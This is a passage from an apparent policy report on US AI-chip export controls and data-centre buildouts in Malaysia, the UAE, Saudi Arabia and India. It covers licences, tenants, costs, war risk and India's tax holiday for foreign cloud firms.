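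Total lending is too broad a measure to show the rule's effect yet. Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, according to Dealogic figures cited by AsiaOne, but almost all of that period was before the rule took effect. Malaysian investment approvals are also a poor guide. They totalled RM95.8 billion in the first half of the year and RM123.5 billion in the first nine months, so if both totals count the same kinds of project, approvals had already slowed sharply in the third quarter.

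Forecasts vary on how long the caution will last. Singapore loan bankers expect loans to buy AI chips to be delayed by six to twelve months, up to twice what Teoh's sources predicted for Malaysian projects. Faisal reported that S&P analysts wrote on 24 November that operators and lenders would probably remain careful about new developments even if BIS reversed the rule immediately. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital had "become more selective" rather than fled.

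A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian project was gloomier, predicting that up to half of the capacity signed for future use in South-East Asia "may not happen". The former manager had also guessed that operators reserved half of their contracted power for Chinese clients, so the forecast amounts to assuming that all those clients leave.

### What operators and governments have done

The clearest loss of a tenant so far followed an Entity List designation rather than the remote-access rule. DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, immediately after BIS added Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, to the list. It told them it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to ChinaTechNews's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. DayOne did not respond to a request for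 comment.

At the rents McKinsey gives, the 18 MW Speedmatrix lease is worth $32 million to $43 million a year, a modest sum for DayOne, which raised $4.5 billion from investors in June. The greater damage is to its plan to sell shares in the United States, which is now on hold. DayOne may try again in 2027, but would first have to convince investors that it has no remaining links to Megaspeed.

Other owners face a similar problem when they try to sell. Garcia Herrero calculates that Bridge and DayOne hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and that American private equity firms own four of the ten. All four owners are considering selling. A buyer who doubts that the Chinese tenants can stay will offer less, so an owner can lose money even if every tenant is still paying rent. YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost an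 eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week the scandal broke, as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed.

Landlords now have more reason to ask who is using the servers in their buildings. Faisal reports that, under the rule, exporters must assume a prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership. Purush expects operators to ask tenants to name the users of their computing and to report changes in ownership. Some companies are waiting for the final text. Serene Nah, who runs the American operator Digital Realty in Asia-Pacific, said on 17 November that it was "still an interim rule".

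Malaysia's government changed its position within eight days. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry said that it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any imported chips had left the country. By 18 November, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix and Johari was telling data centres to comply with the US rule. He promised to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified the requirements, but said he had not yet received evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips.

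After the blacklisting, the ministry asked Malaysia's investment agency to tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies. The instruction covers leases as well as controlled goods, so in this respect it goes further than the US listing.

Singapore's response was more defensive. In a statement on 16 November, its government called the country a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The government was discussing the rule with American officials and affected companies, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised closer scrutiny of data centres, while Indonesia asked the industry how the rule would affect investment.

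### Would American companies take the space?

Landlords may lose little if American cloud companies, which need no country licence, move into the space that Chinese tenants leave. S&P Global's *APAC Data Center Outlook 2026* (2025) reported unprecedented demand from hyperscalers and a continuing shortage of supply. Johor had almost no vacant colocation space in mid-2026, and a finished building with a grid connection saves a company years of waiting.

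The amount of space would make it hard to find new tenants. About 700 MW may be serving Chinese customers. If Google spent all of its planned $15 billion in Malaysia on servers, at the price used earlier, and put them in leased buildings, they would fill about 490 MW. Several American companies together could take the full 700 MW, but probably not within the few months that a heavily indebted landlord can wait. They could also ask for a lower rent, knowing that the landlord needed a tenant. Some older halls would need new cooling before they could hold current racks.

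Chinese tenants may not free up much space. They have few alternatives at home, where chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, according to Garcia Herrero. She cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented foreign computing could grow to 32% of China's total by 2027. Two-thirds of Chinese demand for overseas rentals is in South-East Asia, according to data she cites. Tenants there will therefore probably apply for licences and keep paying rent while they wait, at least until the 17 February 2027 deadline for existing services.

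American companies could also end up serving some of the same customers. In November, ByteDance was close to a $500 million deal for Microsoft servers, according to *TikTok owner nears $500 million deal for Microsoft servers* (Bangura, 2026). A deal of that size outside the United States would probably exceed the rule's threshold and need an end-use licence. With that licence, an American company could lease a hall in Johor and rent computing power to a Chinese firm that had previously used the same building.

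American tenants seem most likely to take over only some of the data centres, choosing large, modern sites near Singapore and leaving older or more remote ones empty. There is no report yet of an American company taking over a Chinese tenant's lease because of the rule. Garcia Herrero suggests watching for this, along with chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and US licence decisions. The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027, and she expects talks before then to shape what happens next.

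## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: large sites under US licences

Washington required licences for AI chips before operators in the Gulf built large sites, whereas operators in Malaysia had installed chips for years before they needed a licence. Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed US permission for large purchases since November 2023, yet both countries have announced bigger AI sites than any in Johor. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would have 5 GW of capacity, more than four times the capacity operating in all of Johor in mid-2026.

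Little of this computing exists yet. By early December 2026, builders had finished the halls for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi but were only starting to test them. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, was running 1.1 MW of Nvidia chips in its cloud in September. Companies have announced many times as many chips for the Gulf as Washington has licensed, and far fewer still are known to be running.

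### State money, energy and Chinese suppliers

G42 leads the Emirati plans. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls the company, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* in The Straits Times (2026). Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns 51% of Humain, and the state oil company Aramco recently acquired the other 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

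Owners like these can start building before a licence arrives because a government can afford to leave a building empty for a year, while a bank may withhold its loan from a project that Washington could refuse. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides the loan into up to $293 million for chips drawing about 25 MW and up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. The state is therefore financing grid connections long before Humain has the chips to use them.

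Even state money looks small beside Humain's targets. The company wants 3 GW by 2030, which would take $90 billion of servers alone at Epoch AI's estimate of $30 million per MW for hardware. Its two shareholders are contributing SR9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) for future investment. The chip loan comes to about $12 million per MW, so Humain has to find most of the hardware cost elsewhere.

Energy also attracts companies to the Gulf, though quick access to a lot of power matters more than its low price. On the prices used earlier, electricity makes up only about 8% of the yearly cost of a 100 MW site in Abu Dhabi. Just Security cites a model in which connecting a 100 MW data centre in the UAE took about 22 months before the 2026 war, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. The supply has limits, however. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter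 of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

Both companies also had to convince Washington that they would not pass American technology to China. G42, which had reported ties to Huawei, said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft then bought a stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board in 2024 (Semafor, *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment*, 2025). This gave G42 an American partner with its own reasons to keep the US government satisfied. Humain pledged not to buy Huawei equipment.

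Humain's pledge covers equipment but not software, so a Saudi data centre could run a Chinese model on American chips without breaking the pledge. Fortune (2025) noted that some Saudi companies, including Aramco, openly use models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. G42 would build the campus on 10 square miles and operate it with American companies. It would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would serve American hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers", and the two governments would work together on stricter customer checks.

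The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that the agreement allowed the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Deliveries were timed to coincide with Emirati investment in the United States. According to Just Security, G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year in earlier discussions. If both figures belonged to the same plan, G42 would have received a fifth of the chips and American companies most of the rest.

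The main plan in Saudi Arabia was a company project rather than a joint campus. Humain and Nvidia announced up to 500 MW of capacity over five years, which would need several hundred thousand chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. In November 2025 they raised this to as many as 600,000 chips over three years, but that figure included sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.

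None of these announcements removed the need for a licence under the 2023 rule.

### Slow licences and their size

In September 2025, Microsoft obtained the first licences for the UAE under President Trump. They allowed it to ship Nvidia GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. Microsoft had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country under licences from the previous administration, and was using these chips to offer models from OpenAI and others.

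These numbers sound larger than they are. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, against about 60,000 for a GB300. If Microsoft converted by TPP, its new licences covered about

60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 5,000 GB300s

or a seventh of what G42 and Humain each received two months later.

That autumn BIS also licensed several billion dollars of Nvidia sales to support Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus. A week earlier, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had complained about how long it was taking to settle the Emirati investments that had to come before the sales. At $30 million per MW, each billion dollars buys hardware for about 33 MW.

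On 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain. Each approval covered 2.1 billion TPP (total processing performance), 2.7 times what the repealed Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a whole country for three years. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had received "the full export control approvals", according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

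Just Security attributes the delays to disagreements within the US government. The Commerce Department reportedly waited for the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, while the State Department hinted at unease about sending sensitive technology there. Members of Congress repeated warnings from the intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with China.

The table separates what companies and governments announced from what followed.

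| Buyer | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Part of $15.2bn of spending, 2023 to 2029 | 60,400 A100-equivalents in September 2025, on top of earlier licences | 21,500 A100-equivalents under the earlier licences | In use for AI services by late 2025 |
| G42 | Up to 500,000 chips a year for the whole UAE | 35,000 GB300-equivalents; no licence needed since July 2026 | A "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026 | First 200 MW of the campus in testing |
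| Humain | Up to 600,000 chips over three years, some in the US | 35,000 GB300-equivalents | At least some in December 2025 | 1.1 MW in September 2026 |

### How many megawatts is 35,000 chips?

Estimates of the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server and network, vary by about half. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, put a gigawatt at roughly 500,000 chips, or 2 kW each. That makes 35,000 chips a 70 MW site. Just Security calls the same number enough for 100 MW. Humain's own figures point a little higher. In October 2026 it announced another 84 MW of Nvidia computing, about 27,000 chips according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is 3.1 kW per chip, although some of them will be the newer and hungrier Vera Rubin. At that rate, 35,000 chips need

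35,000 × 3.1 kW ≈ 109 MW

| Plan | Size | Share that 35,000 chips would fill |
|---|---|---|
| First two buildings in Abu Dhabi | 200 MW | 35–55% |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 7–11% |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 1–2% |
| Humain's first plan with Nvidia | 500 MW | 14–22% |
| Humain's target for 2030 | 3 GW | 2–4% |

The approvals were far smaller than the plans, but this may not have delayed construction. G42 received its licence a year before the first halls on the campus were finished. Humain's licence covered enough chips to draw 70 MW or more, but ten months later its Nvidia cloud was running on 1.1 MW, enough for perhaps 350 to 550 chips. Construction, grid connections and deliveries for these first phases seem to have taken longer than the six months between the May agreements and the November licences.

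The slow start to licensing may still have affected later phases. A company that doubts it will get 500,000 chips a year has less reason to order electrical transformers to power them, and counting finished buildings would not reveal that effect.

### The "lifeline" of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into country group A:5, which includes many American allies. Just Security called the move a lifeline for Gulf AI that gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology.

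The phrase is too strong for the country as a whole. Two law firms' analyses, Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), stress that the rule treats AI chips as an exception. A private Emirati bank that wants its own cluster is still in much the same position as in 2023.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names the approved companies, which need no licence. Two are Emirati: G42 and its cloud business, Core42. The other eight are American: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Emirati government agencies need no licence either, but state-owned corporations and government contractors do. The final recipient and every end user of a shipment must have approval. Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list,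 and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

G42's access is closer to "near-unfettered", since the rule sets no limit on how many chips it can buy. But its approval and Core42's expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company, with American investors owning most of it. A lender to G42 has to consider that the company's right to buy servers without a licence may last only nine months, while the servers last about five years.

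BIS also wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that needs a licence because it is not on the list. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews, MGX had paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule.

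Just Security adds that, before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. This timing does not show that the money influenced either decision. BIS gave different reasons in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), saying that the UAE is a major American defence partner and had supported the US military operation against Iran.

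Saudi Arabia got no such change, so Humain needs a licence for its next large order. According to Just Security, Saudi Arabia and Israel are likely to ask for the treatment the UAE received.

### Security conditions and investment pledges

The U.S. Department of Commerce made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring, but its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gave no details. Two months later, Soliman, who supports the sales, urged the department to publish its requirements for the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and keeping technology from restricted countries. He argued that companies planning a gigawatt site need to know in advance what they will have to do.

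G42 governs its chips with a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, which it says the US has approved. Microsoft says it received its early licences largely because of its work to meet cybersecurity and national security conditions. Outsiders can tell what subjects the conditions cover, but not how strict they are or whether anyone has broken them.

The July rule removed most of these conditions, including the limits on Chinese customers' remote access, for chips that G42 buys without a licence. End-use controls still apply to those chips, and since November 2026 they have included the Bureau of Industry and Security's worldwide limit on serving Chinese firms. The gap in limits on Chinese customers' remote access therefore lasted only about four months.

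BIS still knows less about the UAE than it would under licensing. Humain has to tell BIS what its chips are for before it can buy them, whereas G42 can take delivery without an application. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and G42 has to consider how a violation would affect its chances in April 2027. Both give G42 reason to comply, but they depend on BIS detecting violations.

In return, both countries have promised to invest in the United States. The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion in March 2025, and Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion that November, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. These totals cover far more than data centres. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, made a more specific promise that G42 would match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE.

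The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges before granting the licences, although the department's November statement did not make investment a condition. A licence requirement meant to keep chips from China thus also helped Washington attract investment. Malaysian buyers needed no licence at the time, so Washington had no similar leverage over them.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

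Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 MW and is starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Commissioning means testing the power, cooling and other systems before customers use them. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the milestone on 8 December and said Khazna would soon deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman, another emirate. Neither report gives the number of chips installed.

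The two buildings are part of Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The project's price is $30 billion for 1 GW, about what the servers alone would cost at the rate used earlier. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the first 200 MW. Both have been on the approved list since July, so either can bring in its own chips without drawing on G42's 35,000.

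Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The governments presented the campus in 2025 as a base for serving nearly half the world's population. The two uses are compatible, since local customers would probably need only part of a gigawatt, but they imply quite different splits of capacity between Emirati and foreign users. The reported quotas are the best clue to the actual split, but they cover chip purchases rather than use of the campus.

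### Humain's sites

Humain's plans are further behind. In 2025 it expected to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 MW, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. They were to start with 18,000 Blackwell chips. Humain's Nvidia cloud had 1.1 MW when it launched in September 2026 (Ismail, 2026). The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses the service for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

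| Humain project | Planned size | Known customers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cloud | About 35 MW by mid-2027 | Saudi Ministry of Commerce and others | 1.1 MW running in September |
| October expansion with Nvidia | 84 MW | Unnamed US company, 50 MW | First chips due by year-end |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | None named | Out to tender |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | Nebius, up to 50 MW | First 100 MW under construction |
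| Separate large campus | 6 GW | None named | Infrastructure contractor chosen |

The first two rows may overlap. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW will go to the American customer. The remaining 34 MW is almost exactly what Humain plans for its own cloud by mid-2027. If both rows include the same chips, an American company will use about three-fifths of Humain's largest scheduled batch of computing.

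Humain shares the Oxagon project with the developer DataVolt, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, has signed only a preliminary agreement there. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the site is expected to open in stages from late 2027 and gives its planned capacity as 360 MW, presumably an early part of the 1.5 GW.

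The Riyadh contract covers engineering and construction and should cost about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). That is about $10 million per MW, close to the $9.2 million KPMG gives for Abu Dhabi, so Humain does not seem to be paying much extra for the building. The 6 GW campus is at a much earlier stage, and MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes an arrangement that brings in the contractor early.

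Humain says customers are using more than 90% of its Nvidia cloud, which Middle East AI News takes as evidence that demand exceeds supply. This is weak evidence of demand for gigawatts of capacity, because a handful of customers can fill a 1.1 MW cloud. In September, Middle East AI News reported Humain's 2030 target as 1.9 GW; two months later, Arab News reported it as 3 GW.

Humain also buys from Nvidia's competitors. It has a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 MW over five years, and a plan with Qualcomm for 200 MW starting in 2026. The first Qualcomm delivery was 1,024 accelerators, with the American software company Adobe as first customer, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. Even at 1 kW each, they would draw only about 1 MW of the planned 200 MW. Because AMD and Qualcomm are also American, these orders reduce Humain's dependence on Nvidia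 but not on the US government.

### Missiles, insurance and a new plan

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, exposed the Gulf's data centres to attack. Iran responded to American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, missiles again hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain. The company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

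In an April video, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. Satellite images suggested that construction was continuing, but the war disrupted ports, delayed materials and made it harder to recruit skilled workers from abroad.

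By September the UAE was rethinking the 5 GW project. Four people told Reuters that it would probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. They were also planning interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. Sources expected the first gigawatt to go ahead on the original site with extra protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the project's details.

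A dispersed network could still answer users' requests across the region, but it would be less suited to training the largest models, which need chips close together.

Just Security estimates that the war has made data centres less profitable in the UAE than in the United States, even if it adds only six months to construction, 10% to non-IT building costs and an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of capital cost. The same assumptions can be applied to the 100 MW example, in which Abu Dhabi cost $44 million a year less than Virginia.

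| Added by the war, Abu Dhabi | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 10% on a $920m building, at 13 cents a year per dollar | $12m |
| Insurance at 0.5% of about $4.1bn | $20m |
| Six months' delay ($60m), spread over the building's life | $8m |
| Total | $40m |

The war would wipe out nearly all of Abu Dhabi's advantage. This assumes that the operator has not yet paid for the chips. If it had, and they stood idle, the delay would cost about $430 million instead of $60 million. The assumed insurance rate of 0.5% a year is also low. At that rate, an insurer breaks even only if it expects to pay out the full value of a site at most once every 200 years, but Iranian attacks damaged two data centres in the UAE in a single month. The table also leaves out the cost of air defences, which a company might need as well as insurance.

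Saudi plans have kept growing during the war. Dammam is on the Gulf coast, but Oxagon is on the opposite side of the peninsula from Iran, so Saudi Arabia can choose safer sites more easily than the UAE can.

### Should frontier computing be in the Gulf?

Critics' first worry is that China will benefit. Chips could leave the country, a Chinese company could rent them through an intermediary, or intruders could steal the weights of an American model stored there. Smuggling seems easiest to control at a few very large sites with American operators, where a missing rack is easier to notice than among many small resellers. Renting is harder to detect, and G42 no longer has to describe its customers to BIS before each purchase. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, has called some of the criticism "inaccurate" and argues that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US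 decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

A second worry is that the United States is giving up control over computing, even if no chip or model ever reaches China. Just Security argues that this control may be one of Washington's most valuable assets, and that the July rule gave much of it away without visible concessions in return. A government with several gigawatts of data centres on its territory would have some influence over the American companies that depend on them. It could threaten to tax the sites, cut their power or demand access, and the United States could respond only by withholding future chips. That threat would carry some weight, because the sites' owners need new servers every few years.

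Supporters answer that the Gulf will build data centres anyway, so it is better that they run on American technology. Soliman writes that the licences keep the region "anchored to the American technology stack" as it grows. An analyst quoted in The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025) described Microsoft's approvals as a shift from blanket restriction to "managed diffusion". As in the dispute over the Diffusion Rule, this argument about market share looks stronger for the long run than for 2026, because Huawei had few chips to spare.

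Soliman also argues that the United States must add computing capacity overseas to stay ahead of China. A data centre in Abu Dhabi adds to the capacity American companies can use if they have chips but not enough electricity to run them. If chips are scarce, the ones installed there could have been used in Texas instead. Both shortages have occurred at different times and places, but long American queues for grid connections make the supporters' case plausible, at least for companies that can't get power at home.

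Capital is a weaker reason to build in the Gulf, because Emirati and Saudi money can pay for data centres in the United States, as both governments have promised, without putting any chips within range of Iranian missiles. In return for allowing Gulf sites, Washington mainly gets these governments' willingness to invest, along with their promises on China. The July rule left Washington some leverage over the UAE, because G42 still has to become an American company or ask BIS for approval by April 2027.

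## India: expansion without a country-wide licence requirement

In practice, an Indian company with no Chinese parent has never needed a US licence to import AI chips for Indian customers. Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed one for large purchases since 2023, and most buyers in Malaysia have needed one since November 2026. Easy access to chips had not made India a large AI hub, however. The country had about 1.5 to 1.7 GW of data-centre capacity in 2025, not much more than the Malaysian state of Johor had by mid-2026.

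Since October 2025, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, have announced much bigger plans. Their investments total more than $250 billion, though this figure counts some of them twice. Very little of the planned capacity is running yet.

### India's status under US rules

| US rule | India's position | Effect on an Indian buyer with no Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|
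| October 2023 licensing rule | In no D group, and also in A:5 | No licence |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Middle tier | Licence and a cap on paper, never enforced |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Not among the five named countries | No licence, unless the chips will serve Chinese firms above the threshold |

BIS has given few reasons for these outcomes. India's treatment in 2023 followed from its place on much older country lists, and in 2025 it was in the middle tier by default. BIS cited diversion risks when it named the five countries in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes, but the BIS press release on the rule doesn't mention those countries or the ones the rule left out.

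Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia had acted as transshipment networks, which pass goods on to other destinations. On that view, BIS left India out because chips were not known to be being diverted through it in the same way.

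The two governments have also encouraged chip sales, without promising anything about licences. In a joint statement of 7 February 2026, they said they would "significantly increase trade in technology products", including graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) and other data-centre goods (Press Information Bureau, *United States India Joint Statement*, 2026). South Asian Herald (2026) reports that the framework also includes cooperation on export controls and investment reviews. *India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure* (Aryan, 2026) describes an easing of India's own rules for importing information technology.

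In October 2025 Malaysia promised to align with all US export controls, but the United States still imposed a country-wide licence requirement on it a year later. India made a weaker promise, only to cooperate, and stayed exempt. BIS's view of diversion therefore seems to have mattered more than diplomatic commitments. India has also joined the United States and other Indo-Pacific partners in the declaration behind Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) lists this among the reasons India now looks like a trusted alternative to South-East Asia.

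### Why companies build in India

Servers in other countries still handle most of the data of India's 1.4 billion people. In an interview for *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres* (Rajshekhar, 2026), the head of a Bangalore data-centre company put the share at 90%, including social media and video. Localisation rules are bringing some of that data back to India. The central bank, for example, has required companies to store payment data in the country since 2018. Some Indian firms are also moving data back by choice, because they worry that American laws or an American supplier could cut off their access. Microsoft briefly cut off Nayara Energy, a refiner with Russian backing, in 2025. That worry helps Indian cloud companies more than it helps Google or Amazon, since an American company can cut off a customer in India as easily as one in the United States.

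*India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026) also attributes the investment to India's role as a base for technology talent. Talent is probably a better reason to open a software office than a data centre, which needs few permanent staff. It may still help to sell the computing, because customers with large engineering teams are already in India.

Undersea cables matter more to the choice of site. Mumbai and Chennai, where many of them land, hold 47% and 20% of India's colocation capacity, according to Outlook Business' *India’s Data Centre Boom*. Google also chose a coastal city, Visakhapatnam in Andhra Pradesh.

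Problems elsewhere have sent more business to India. *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026), which summarises research by the brokerage ICICI Securities, describes capacity shortages in Europe and North America, while developers in India are still assembling land for more than 10.5 GW. BOOM's *Blocked In Virginia, Built In Vizag* reports that opponents in the United States blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Rajshekhar also cites the Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres as a reason for the shift.

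Indian conglomerates can offer foreign companies power as well as land. Reliance plans to supply its campus at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, from 10 GW of its own surplus solar capacity, but that may not be enough for the 3 GW of data centre capacity it wants there. The Bangalore executive estimated that a 1 GW data centre running on solar alone would need 5 GW of panels, plus storage. At that ratio, 10 GW of panels would support 2 GW of data centre capacity.

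State governments compete hard for these projects. Andhra Pradesh gave Google's project 480 acres and incentives worth Rs 220 billion (about $2.4 billion) over 20 years, equal to 16% of Google's planned investment. The state has also licensed the project to buy and distribute its own electricity. Telangana offers power at the cost of generating it, and Odisha offers 30% off electricity bills for five years.

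Andhra Pradesh also takes one rupee, or about 1.1 US cents, off each kWh for 15 years for both Google and Reliance. For the 100 MW site in the earlier cost example, that would save about $12 million a year at full load, a little over 1% of the yearly cost. The discount could be worth up to Rs 31.1 billion to Reliance, which implies average consumption of

31.1 billion kWh ÷ (15 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 237 MW

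Reliance has announced 1 GW there. So the state has either capped the discount or expects the site to fill slowly.

### The tax holiday to 2047

In February 2026 the government announced a tax holiday for foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres. It runs from the 2026–27 tax year to 2046–47, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026).

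India taxes foreign companies on income that arises in the country, or that the law treats as arising there because of property or a business connection. Without the tax holiday, a tax officer could argue that a server in Visakhapatnam lets India tax part of what an American company earns from a customer in Tokyo. Rao's *Budget 2026 Explainer* gives the rate on such income as about 35% before surcharges.

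To qualify, the foreign company must not own or operate any of the data centre's infrastructure. It must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller and give the government the information it asks for. An Indian company has to run the site, but the official answers in TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* allow for the two companies to belong to the same group. If they do, the tax authorities will accept a price equal to the Indian company's costs plus 15%, an arrangement known as a safe harbour.

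Suppose an American cloud company has an Indian subsidiary that owns a 100 MW site and its servers, which together cost $900 million a year. The parent sells the computing to customers in Europe and Japan for $1,300 million and has $65 million of other costs. The subsidiary pays tax at an assumed 25%.

| | Indian subsidiary | American parent |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $1,035m (cost plus 15%) | $1,300m |
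| Costs | $900m | $1,100m, mostly paid to the subsidiary |
| Profit | $135m | $200m |
| Indian tax with the holiday | $34m | None |
| Indian tax without it | $34m | Up to $70m |

The parent saves $70 million a year if India would otherwise have taxed its whole profit, and $35 million if India would have taxed half of it. The larger saving is nearly four-fifths of the site's electricity bill in the earlier example. India still collects $34 million from the subsidiary. The parent may also owe tax at home, which would reduce the benefit.

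If the parent also serves an Indian bank, India taxes the reseller's profit on the sale. Rao reads the tax holiday as also exempting the parent's own income from that sale, which would make it broader than the usual description of it as a tax break on foreign customers' business.

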